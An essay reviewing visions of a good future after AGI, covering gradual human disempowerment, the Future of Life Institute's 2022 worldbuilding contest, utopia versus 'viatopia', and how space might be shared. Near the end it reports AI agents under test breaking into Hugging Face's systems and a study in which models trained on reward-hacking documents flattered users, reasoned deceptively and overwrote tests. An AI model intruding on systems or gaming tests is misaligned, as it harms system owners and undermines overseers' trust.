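The second step is the important one. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. Kulveit and colleagues say we overlook how much the economy's dependence on people protects us because we have never lived without it.

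Governments need people too. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending (the figures here are invented). A general strike would soon ruin it. If AI companies later pay 95 per cent of its taxes, the same strike costs it at most 5 per cent of its revenue, and it can wait for the strike to end. If its soldiers are machines, it also no longer has to worry that they will refuse to fire on the strikers. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

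Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, so those that killed too many of them tended to die out. This limit disappears if AIs can keep an ideology going.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who still have little influence over the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. People might also get little warning. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before machines can do every job.

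Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to give everyone an income, would only move the problem. People would then depend on the government for everything when it no longer depended on them.

The best historical evidence comes from states funded mainly by oil. These states are often less attentive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway has enormous oil revenues but remains a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are already strong. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if machines did all of that.

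*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumption seems open to doubt, because millions of people who had just lost their jobs would still have votes, and they could elect a government that closed the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that the companies would be rich enough to fight back, and that a country which closed its data centres would fall behind its rivals. These are good reasons to expect the resistance to fail in some countries, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere.

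Other recent work describes the same danger but differs on where to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the process as a chain in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the response would have to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and by meeting people's needs. That is sensible, but somebody has to keep meeting those needs once doing so brings no advantage. The essay *liberty by design* asks how to redesign institutions so that they keep representing people they no longer depend on.

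Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital and counting how many major company decisions AI makes. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Which visions have an answer?

None of the ten works fully answers this argument, and most came out before it. But four of the contest worlds contain part of an answer.

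In "To Light", every human owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. An owner is in a stronger position than someone on a basic income, because a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate everybody's property. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that nobody yet knows how such shares should work and that "we need to figure it out very soon". The shares would be worthless if whoever controlled the police stopped enforcing them.

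In "Computing Counsel", people build AIs to need a human at the centre, which recreates the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. A company whose AIs wait for a person to decide will usually be slower than a competitor whose AIs don't, so the design would have to be compulsory, and governments would have to resist exempting themselves.

People in "Digital Nations" can belong to several nations and leave any of them. An AI who leads one nation recruits citizens with a video, and Whitaker stresses that the AI persuades people rather than forcing them. Nations that compete for members have a reason to treat them well, but only as long as they gain something from each additional citizen. Otherwise, a citizen's threat to leave wouldn't give the nation a reason to treat them better.

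"Core Central" removes the competition by giving the whole world one AGI, so no rival can gain by pushing people aside, but it leaves people completely dependent on that system. Burden told the Future of Life Institute that the AGI might nudge society towards its own longer view with measures that are unpopular at first, and he acknowledged a risk of totalitarianism. CSER's summary places the system's main computer underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. This stops any one country from owning it, but also puts it far from voters who might want to switch it off.

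The two remaining contest worlds are weaker here. "Crossing Points" relies on a basic income, which Kulveit and colleagues say moves the problem to the state. In the America of "Peace Through Prophecy", Congress chooses measures such as life expectancy and social trust, and a law generally passes if prediction markets expect it to improve them. Elected representatives still set the goals, but the forecasts would increasingly come from whoever had the most money and the best AI.

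Outside the contest, Amodei comes closest to addressing the problem. He says that AI doesn't naturally favour democracy and that society may need a new economic system, but he doesn't describe one. "AI 2027" ends with a small committee in control of everything, which makes the problem worse. The AI in "Friendship is Optimal" looks after people because its goal is to satisfy them, so they don't have to be useful to it. But they have no other protection if that goal is mistaken.

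In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks how people could still have meaningful lives in a world where nobody needs human work. Kulveit and colleagues fear we will end up in that world, and they ask why anyone would go on feeding people whose work isn't needed.

### Minds, animals, faith and children

"Digital Nations" is the only one of the six contest worlds that takes the feelings of AIs seriously. A very controlling upbringing leaves its digital persons stunted or even suicidal, while a liberal one is good for them and, conveniently, also makes them safe for humans. The host asked Whitaker whether he would change his mind about raising children, or running societies, if a strict and oppressive upbringing turned out to work better for digital persons. Whitaker said he was open to correction but found that hard to believe. The harder case is when the best upbringing for the AI isn't the safest for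 humans, so somebody has to choose between the two.

Animals get even less attention. The people of "Digital Nations" cut back factory farming, but they do it for the climate. When the host of the "To Light" interview mentioned animals, Yass hoped that people could tell an AI to look at humans and animals, find out what they want and do it. This is harder than it sounds, because what they want can conflict, as when a fox wants to eat a hen. One of the finalists that Wagner recommended is a comic about a future in which AI lets people communicate with animals.

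Religion hardly appears outside *Deep Utopia*, where Bostrom considers both worship and inherited traditions. In "Peace Through Prophecy", a community can gather in a town around a shared faith, just as it can around surfing or heavy metal. Billions of people would find it strange to see faith ranked with hobbies. If religion had shrunk to a hobby by 2045, that would be one of the largest changes in human history, and an author ought to explain it.

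Few authors discuss how many children people would have, although several imagine longer lives. If nobody in "To Light" died and births added 1 per cent to the population each year, the population would double in about 70 years. If every newborn received an equal share of humanity's resources, each existing share would halve in that time. If newborns received nothing, Yass's equal world would soon have a large class of people without property.

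Authors are much better at including people who refuse the new world, who appear in at least four of the ten works: "To Light", "Crossing Points", "Core Central" and "Friendship is Optimal". One reason may be that refusal creates conflict, which is good material for a story. Yass said that *Terra Ignota*, a series of semi-utopian novels, had taught him to look for the tensions in a good future, because "that's where the story is". A quarrel over a miracle pill is easier to dramatize than a gradual fall in the birth rate.

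These visions can also easily overlook people who lose out during the transition. FLI encouraged entrants to cover every year from 2022 to 2045, but *Deep Utopia* and "Machines of Loving Grace" both begin with very powerful AI already in place. A bookkeeper might lose her job in 2029 and not get a basic income until 2035. An account of 2045 alone could truthfully describe her as well off but would omit those six years.

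Plans for undoing a mistake are rare too. Midway through "AI 2027", researchers shut down a dangerous system and go back to an older model. The safety agreement in "Peace Through Prophecy" is provisional, and "Core Central" can remove a faulty part, though not its own centre. In another contest entry, people regularly practise survival skills, such as lighting a fire with twigs, in case the AGI stops working. These skills might save some lives, but they couldn't feed a city of ten million people.

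### Who writes them

Where we know a writer's job, it usually involves ideas or computers. Yass is a programmer, Wagner an aerospace engineer and Bostrom a philosopher. Amodei runs an AI company, and seven academics in Cambridge wrote "Core Central". One of the Cambridge team told FLI that optimism has a bad name because people associate it with a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism, and asked for a wider range of visions. The contest attracted people from 44 countries, but entrants who already knew FLI's work had an advantage because they knew what AGI was and why people feared it.

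"Digital Nations" is the best test of whether the author's location matters, though it is less of an outsider's view than one might expect from a team writing in Kenya. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Whitaker says he arrived in Kenya in 2014 and learned of the contest through the books of Max Tegmark, who heads the institute. He and Findley, who has since moved back to the UK, had already spent a lot of time on their world when they felt something was missing and invited Kamande, a science educator, to join.

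The result still differs in more than its setting, because it gives more attention than any of the other nine works to people harmed by somebody else's technology. Its first big event is the loss of a country to the sea. African countries open their borders to trade and travel, and Congo is free of extreme poverty by about 2038, but populations grow faster than wealth. The authors could see some of this beginning. Whitaker described years of extreme drought eight hours' drive north of Nairobi, and Kamande spoke of two lakes in the Rift Valley that were starting to merge. Kenya gets most of its electricity from renewable sources, so it is suffering from a problem it did little to cause.

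The team is about as hopeful about AI as everyone else. In the team's vision, digital persons advance people's moral knowledge and help reduce inequality, without being forced to be kind. Whitaker's main theme is that problems are solvable. Living in Nairobi seems to have changed which problems the team noticed, but not how much they trusted AI to help solve them.

### What a short vision can fairly leave out

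Authors can fairly answer most of these complaints by saying that they couldn't include everything, and that leaving something out doesn't mean claiming it doesn't exist. An FLI entrant had at most 5,750 words for two stories and 14 answers, plus a timeline. A novelist who stopped to explain pensions, churches and the treatment of farm animals would lose most readers.

This is a fair defence when the outcome doesn't depend on the missing part. We can check by filling the gap in the least convenient way and seeing whether the future still looks good. The world of "To Light" would be just as good if everybody in it had given up football. But if the government in "Crossing Points" halved the basic income because it no longer needed anyone's vote or taxes, most of what made that world attractive would disappear. "Crossing Points" therefore needed to explain what would prevent this. Animals are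 a harder case. If people in 2045 keep three times as many chickens in cages, every human in the story may be just as happy, and whether the future is still good depends on how much the chickens matter.

Bostrom's book is so long that lack of space can't excuse its omissions, but he does tell readers what he is assuming. Readers of a cheerful story in which the basic income always arrives may not notice that this is an assumption.

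## Should a vision name a destination or only a good position to choose from?

Several philosophers think a vision of life after AGI should leave the final society unspecified and describe only a position from which people could choose one well.

### The case for naming a destination

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he finds "just a void" when he asks what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like, and that he has no clue himself. People can work against bad outcomes without a picture of a good one, but Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* argues that this is not enough, because humanity could avoid extinction and still fall far short of what was possible. A ministry responsible only for preventing extinction would have no reason to object if one company came to own the solar system, as long as everyone survived.

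Rivals also need to know what they would be sharing. In Drexler's example, a government has to know roughly what half of the larger stock is worth before it will stop trying for 90 per cent. Backcasting, the exercise in Foresight's course, can't begin until somebody has chosen an end point.

### Popper's case against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, traced utopian planning to an argument that sounds like common sense. An action is rational only if it serves some end, so people who want to act rationally in politics should first decide what the ideal society is. Popper found this view all too attractive and thought it led to violence:

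1. Science can't tell people which ends to choose.
2. People who disagree about the ideal society therefore can't always settle the matter by argument, and their quarrel comes to resemble a religious one.
3. Planners can act on only one ideal, so they have to win over or crush anyone with a different one.
4. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and people's ideas change on the way.
5. Planners must then either change course, which may waste the earlier sacrifices, or silence the people who ask them to.

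Popper also argued that nobody can predict where history is going. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Someone who designed an ideal society in 1900 could not have allowed for the contraceptive pill, and a designer today would have to allow for everything a superintelligence might discover. This is a good argument against a detailed plan but a weak one against a general aim, since people in 1900 could want fewer children to die of infections without foreseeing penicillin.

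Popper advised working on the "elimination of concrete evils", for example by guaranteeing a minimum income or building hospitals. He thought people could agree on these evils more easily, because those who suffer from them can describe them to everyone else. He did not object to ambitious reforms, and saw no reason why an international police force shouldn't work.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the planners have power and won't revise their ideal. The winners of FLI's contest disagree about nearly everything, and none of them can crush the others. But Popper's argument becomes much stronger once one vision has power behind it. AI could make the danger worse, since Forethought suggests that AGI could enforce a commitment indefinitely. Popper's planners had to worry that people would change their minds, but a blueprint enforced by machines might stay in place even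 if everyone did.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) agrees with Popper about utopias but thinks fixing one evil at a time won't be enough when many huge problems arrive at once. He compares this piecemeal method to hill-climbing. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill and stay there, even with a mountain across the valley.

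### How small is the target?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) gives another reason to distrust a destination that sounds good. It measures futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, one better than 99.99 per cent of possibilities, is worth 1. It calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They think even this world could fall far short of 0.5 because of one mistake. Its people might own digital minds as we own software, and most of the minds in existence might be much worse off than they could have been. If people gave digital minds the vote instead, digital voters would soon outnumber human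 ones, and anyone who thinks human values are special might see that as the loss of nearly everything.

Their toy model gives each future a random score between 0 and 1 on several independent factors, then multiplies the scores to get the future's value. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only about 0.07. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of about 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them has a value of 0.48.

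The result comes from multiplying the scores. Someone who thinks a free and happy world keeps most of its value despite one serious mistake would average them instead, and would find good futures much easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more generally that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a splendid civilisation that fills the Milky Way achieves only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On this view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system.

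Many people would take this as a reason to reject the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that put a ceiling on value, but find most of them demanding as well. For example, once good things in a vast civilisation reached their ceiling, adding more could not make up for the bad things, and even very rare bad things might add up to an enormous amount. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* usefully points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wildly better than the present, and that all the joy in it would be real.

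If the target is this small, people are unlikely to hit it by accident, which is a reason to aim. But they are also unlikely to identify it correctly today. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the most likely way to hit it is for some people to develop roughly accurate moral views and then trade with everyone else. That would make it more important to protect people's ability to learn and bargain than to choose a destination now.

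### Many communities, or a long pause

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that people are too different for any single community to be best for a monk, a gambler and a mother of six. He proposes a framework in which many communities pursue their own utopias and nobody may impose their vision on others. A community can be as strict as its members like, and may ban private property or television, because anyone who hates the rules can leave. Nozick expects this to work better than designing a utopia, since people would abandon the communities that failed and copy the ones that succeeded. The framework accommodates many ways of life but, as Karnofsky noticed, gives readers little to picture.

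It also tests communities only by whether their members stay. A community that treated its members splendidly and its animals horribly might lose nobody.

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good life is before making choices they can't undo. MacAskill now thinks it might not need to be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. But people with very different beliefs, such as Catholics and communists, would still need time to be persuaded by its conclusions.

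In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai doubts that reflection would settle much, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better and hold moral views partly to win status, though few will admit it. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it.

### Deals that every side prefers

Drexler's "Paretotopia" doesn't require people to agree about values. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler looks for futures within reach that would leave almost everyone better off than today and that a wide range of current powers would strongly prefer. The US and China, for example, could want such a future for entirely different reasons.

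Tomasik (2013) pointed out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may also gain from compromise. Suppose one group wants to settle the galaxy and another wants to prevent suffering. They could agree to settle the galaxy but ban creating minds that suffer. Each would get most of what it wanted, whereas a fight would leave one of them with nothing.

"Better than today" is a weak requirement, though. It would be met if one company owned nearly every star and everyone else became slightly richer. Drexler's requirement that many powers strongly prefer the outcome rules out deals that offer those powers only slight gains, but it doesn't protect those who take no part in the bargaining, such as animals and future digital minds. Bargaining can also encourage threats. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if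 groups threaten to create what others most dread, and some carry out their threats, the future could end up worse than nothing.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's viatopia is an intermediate stage on the way to a very good future. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should head for even if they don't know their final destination. He describes it by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing a direction well, such as keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time.

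In a note, MacAskill defines viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This definition can give odd results, so his list is a better guide. A society with a 55 per cent chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 45 per cent chance of extinction qualifies, because its expected value is about 0.52, but one that is certain to become a common-sense utopia worth 0.2 does not. Most people would much rather live in the second society, and so, presumably, would anyone who wanted the very low risk on his list.

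Another commenter, Simon, suggested that ordinary markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that markets can be efficient while billions of people stay poor, and that it is often mostly redistribution that lifts them out of poverty. Simon agreed that he had said too little about redistribution, but still thought it was better to start from existing institutions than from scratch.

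### Who gets the stars?

Simon also asked where MacAskill's approach and piecemeal reform would lead to different actions. Space is a good test because nobody is suffering today from how countries have divided the stars. A follower of Popper who always chose the most urgent evil might not get to the subject until it was too late.

The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth. Forethought points out that a country that captured much of it could dominate the others without going to war. The likely default is "seizers keepers", in which whoever takes a resource first keeps it indefinitely. Forethought also expects large-scale space settlement to happen only a few years after governments realise it is coming.

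People who want to name a destination disagree widely about which one. Some would give everyone an equal share. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* describes an opposite view, held by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thinks colonising planets and mining asteroids would be so dangerous that humanity should refrain even once it can do both. The table shows what each approach might imply for a treaty negotiator today. Only the entries for Deudney and viatopia are based on proposals about space. The others are inferred from the general idea behind each approach.

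| Approach | Aim | What to negotiate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Destination: equal shares** | Everyone owns the same amount of space. | Common ownership, and rules for dividing it |
| **Destination: Deudney** | People don't settle space. | A permanent ban on colonies and mining |
| **Nozick's framework** | Many communities live as they choose. | Rules against conquest, and a way home for anyone who wants to leave |
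| **Paretotopia** | Every major power gains. | A guaranteed share for each power before anyone knows who would win a race |
| **Long reflection** | People decide after a debate. | A ban on settlement until the debate is over |
| **Viatopia** | People can still choose well later. | No claims beyond the solar system without international agreement |

Under Forethought's proposal in the last row, scientific missions could go ahead. Limits on using space resources might start only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the earth's, and any new law could expire after, say, 20 years unless governments renewed it. Somebody could propose the clause on claims in the next treaty without much opposition, because few governments expect to reach another star soon.

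All six approaches give some reason to oppose "seizers keepers", so people who disagree about the destination could probably sign the same clause against it. They would disagree again when deciding what to do with the stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any allocation will be a catastrophe according to some moral views. Equal shares, for instance, would give star systems to people who had no use for them or would use them to do harm.

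### The power to enforce a framework

Somebody has to stop communities from invading their neighbours or locking their members in. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state. But an enforcer strong enough to restrain a community armed with superintelligence would also be strong enough to rule everyone. It also could not be neutral, because it would have to decide whether a community may own digital minds, and whether a mind that somebody runs for one task and then deletes has a right to leave. Distance would also delay enforcement. If a community were four light years away, an order would take four years to reach it, and anyone sent to enforce the order would take longer.

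In *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, Pope proposes establishing norms now and keeping them until space colonisation is well under way. He expects some libertarians to call this permanent tyranny, and replies that a future in which a few selfish people close off everyone else's options is hardly a good one. He is right that leaving such norms unenforced is dangerous, but whoever enforces them could be dangerous too. Forethought finds several arrangements for developing superintelligence promising, including a coalition of democratic countries with power balanced between them. Such a coalition might be a safer enforcer because no member could act alone, though the members might still collude, or fail to agree when they needed to act.

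### Waiting is also a choice

A ban on space settlement would benefit some people and harm others from the first day. Deudney would get what he wants for as long as the ban lasted, while someone who wanted to live on Mars might die before it ended. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owned a vast swarm of solar collectors around the sun would control the future, because no economy on earth could compete. A ban could therefore reward a country that secretly or openly broke it, at the expense of those that kept their promise to wait.

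Forethought accepts that each side would be tempted to cheat, but expects the other to find out and respond in kind, so that both do better by keeping the agreement. This seems more plausible for power stations and rockets, which are hard to hide, than for improvements in software.

The best reason to wait is that waiting too long is easier to correct than settling too early. A country that waits 20 years can still settle a planet afterwards, but it may never recover a star system that someone else has taken. Temporary agreements can also be easier to sign. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the US to join. However, no member of Intelsat could have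 used those nine years to become permanently dominant, whereas the strongest country under a temporary space treaty might do so and then refuse to renew it.

Tristan Katz, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, thinks that if superintelligence is as risky as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe. Katz adds that anyone who publishes a positive vision should say so.

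### Could people agree on a viatopia?

David Mathers asked MacAskill why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that expecting a useful consensus was "an intellectual utopianism in itself".

MacAskill's essay contains a partial answer. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still know that a good education will help. Parents agree more easily on the value of education than on the best life, but they fight over what schools should teach about sex and religion, because they disagree about how to live.

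The same thing happens with MacAskill's lists. Almost everyone wants less war and a lower risk of catastrophe, but fewer people would accept the conditions for steering. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may see a programme of reflection on values as an attack on her faith. Keeping every option open also means leaving people free to create minds that suffer, which many would like to rule out permanently.

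Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power. That omission is easy to fix, since Forethought had already put preventing autocracy first in its list of possible actions. The disagreement over values is harder to resolve, because people who want different outcomes from a debate will want different rules for it.

Another newsletter reader suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which society never settles on a final answer and can always improve. This would protect people from committing to a mistake. But some good things, such as a lifelong partnership, require commitment, and if people hold a galaxy in reserve forever, it will stay empty, just as it would if they took Deudney's advice.

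## What came of these visions in practice?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped its 2022 contest would encourage more positive thinking and bring it policy ideas, collaborators and better messages. It got 144 entries, a podcast series and some enthusiastic winners, but there is much less evidence that it got anything else.

### The contest's four goals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its contest page that it hopes the winning worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives". It mentions the podcast and "other media engagement work", but doesn't name a policy, grant or hire that came from an entry. It also doesn't mention a film or magazine that used one of the stories, although it had considered both.

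The Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast seems to have had a small audience, at least on Zencastr, one of the services that carry it. Zencastr lists 241 plays for *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?*, the interview about "Peace Through Prophecy"; 78 for *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, about "To Light"; and 31 for *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?*, about "Hall of Mirrors". Other services would add to these figures, perhaps greatly, but FLI wanted to counter a culture of gloomy films, and that would take millions of listeners.

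The contest did more for some of the people who entered. Mako Yass told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that worldbuilding was "really useful", because a vivid picture of an ambitious project helps people believe they can build it. Michael Vassar, who led the team behind "Hall of Mirrors", had a lot of fun and found that the work made his thinking more concrete, but he told FLI that his basic view of where the world was going had hardly changed for years. People who volunteer to spend weeks imagining a hopeful world are probably quite hopeful already, so FLI would have learned more by asking all 352 entrants for their views of the future before and after the contest.

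"Peace Through Prophecy" contains a political programme. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, presents it as a "Plan B". Plan A, which he says is the usual one on LessWrong, is to build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. In Plan B, governments become wise enough to slow AI down together, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment. Wagner concedes that reforms like his take so long that they might be very helpful in 2070 but not by 2030.

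Futarchy, Robin Hanson's system of governing by prediction market, is central to Wagner's plan. One reader replied by citing a 2021 analysis by Vaintrob, which concluded that effective altruists should not spend resources promoting futarchy. This was only one reader, but effective altruists were among the people most likely to take up the idea.

The Future of Life Institute also had a precedent in mind. In its announcement, it claimed that several of its current policy initiatives had begun at the 2019 summit where people role-played an imagined future, but it didn't name them. The easiest to trace is the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to their users, which Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors discussed in a 2020 paper, *AI Loyalty*. The paper supports his account of that proposal but not the claim about several initiatives, and publishing a proposal is far short of making it law.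 The paper appeared about a year after the summit, so four years should have been long enough for the 2022 contest to produce something similar.

The contest introduced some people to each other. Vassar answered a call for collaborators, talked to several people and teamed up with Matija Franklin, a doctoral student working on AI ethics and alignment. FLI wanted to meet people from outside its usual circle, but Vassar had once been president of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Wagner learned of the contest on a forum that FLI's staff also used, though he then recruited a history teacher and an artist who might never have entered otherwise.

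Before FLI announced the winners, Wagner listed his four favourite finalists, including his own entry. Those four won the first prize, both second prizes and one of the third prizes. He may have good judgement, but the judges also seem to have had much the same taste as regular readers of that forum. FLI later invited podcast listeners to write in if they wanted to work with any of the teams.

### From hopeful worlds to warnings

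The remaining goal was better messaging, and the best evidence on that is FLI's later work. One of the organisers had called the contest a "springboard" for exploring other scenarios, including more radical ones, but FLI doesn't seem to have held a second worldbuilding contest of that kind. It helped with Foresight's 2024 hackathon, but its next big creative contest was about danger.

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest *Superintelligence Imagined* asked entrants to explain "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" It was open from 31 May to 31 August and drew more than 180 submissions. FLI had planned to give five winners $10,000 each, but liked one film so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000. The film, Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, is about television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a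 doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why it might be a threat. The other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future and a graphic novel about a crew returning from Mars.

Another winner, the YouTuber Dr Waku, interviewed Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without this contest. The brief also made success easier to recognise, because it asked for work that could reach people new to these ideas and teach them something, whereas the 2022 rules asked for a world that people would like to live in.

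FLI's change of subject was broadly consistent with its aim in 2022, which was to add a positive message to its warnings rather than replace them. By 2024 several large companies were openly trying to build AI more capable than people, and FLI thought the public had heard too little about what that could mean. One of the judges was still pleased to find an entry that was not "all doomy".

FLI's positive message has changed too. In 2025 Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for building powerful AI tools but not AGI, at least until people know how to control it. FLI's other positive work since then includes the essay's creative contest, the *Tomorrow's AI* website and the grant to Foresight. FLI's page about the 2022 contest now links to a statement against unsafe superintelligence and to Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*, which argues that the superintelligent agents companies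 are racing to build would absorb power rather than grant it.

Yass won first prize with a world where an AI that cares about people immediately hands control back to them. That might still be possible with an aligned AI, but it would be an awkward story for FLI to promote today. Another winner, "Hall of Mirrors", is closer to FLI's present position because its people keep their only AGI in quarantine.

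### Checking the timelines

A complete contest entry contains ten events and five figures for 2022 to 2026, so the 20 finalists together could have listed 200 events, some of which would come true by luck.

The table compares parts of two winning worlds, taken from Wagner's excerpts and Vassar's interview, with what had happened by October 2026. Wagner gives dates for most of his claims, but Vassar describes conditions that last until 2045.

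| World | In the story | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Peace Through Prophecy** | In 2024 China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. | China announced a national "AI Plus" drive in 2024, and many local governments adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. |
| **Peace Through Prophecy** | Governments start to use prediction markets to choose policies. | The markets have grown enormously, but mostly as a form of betting. |
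| **Peace Through Prophecy** | Concern about powerful AI grows in the 2030s. | Heads of leading AI companies are already calling for a slower pace. |
| **Peace Through Prophecy** | The US and China cooperate on AI safety after a near-war in 2038. | They have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. |
| **Hall of Mirrors** | Almost nobody outside DeepMind funds or works on AGI. | Several rich companies are trying to build it. |

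Wagner's guess about China was good. But in his story the campaign matters because it starts a race between governments to make better decisions, and there is little sign of such a race.

Wagner was also right that prediction markets would spread, though not about what people would use them for. Futrelle (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, reports that monthly trading rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. People can bet on who will win a match or who will be a bridesmaid at Taylor Swift's wedding, whereas governments in Wagner's America consult the markets about new laws. *How Markets Price Reality* treats the markets as a problem that public institutions have to govern. One obvious problem is that an official can bet on a decision and then make it. The boom might still help Wagner's idea a little, since a city that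 wanted to try it would now have plenty of experienced traders.

Events have moved faster than in Wagner's story. Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks that same month, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wagner's fictional countries go much further, merging their leading laboratories, nationalising chip factories and banning dangerous research, but only in 2040.

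In three of the winning worlds, a scare makes people take safety seriously. A real one came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. This response is far weaker than anything in the three stories, but the governments in Wagner's story took two years to reach an agreement, so it is too early to say that a scare doesn't work.

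Wagner called his world the most realistic story he could tell under unrealistic constraints. He did not offer it as a forecast, and he added a note asking readers not to take it as evidence that alignment would resolve itself.

In his 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar said his best guess was that AGI would come "much more slowly" than in his story. The contest's rules required entries to depict AGI by 2040, so he presumably expected it later than that. In his story, high computing costs and a lack of funding hold AI back.

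Since then, AI has improved very quickly. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was new when Vassar gave his interview. By May 2026, METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times as long.

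Vassar could still be right, because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. He might not count today's best models as AGI, since even the "narrow" AI in his world could in theory replace every office worker. But AGI arriving after 2040 looks much less likely than it did in 2023, and nothing like the funding shortage he described has happened.

The speed matters more to Vassar's world than to most because his main reason for thinking people would survive was that AGI would be slow. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people still to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a per cent chance of survival. That figure is only his opinion, but someone who shares it should find the world of 2026 alarming.

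### Stories for machines to read

A newer use for positive stories is as training data for language models. A model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, adding positive stories might make models behave better.

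Anthropic researchers tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program it checks. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Claude often does this and another claiming that it never does, and trained models on each. The documents discussed cheating without showing how to do it. Models trained on the first set became slightly more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite tests. The second set made little or no difference. The usual later training, which teaches a model to be a helpful assistant, removed the worst behaviour.

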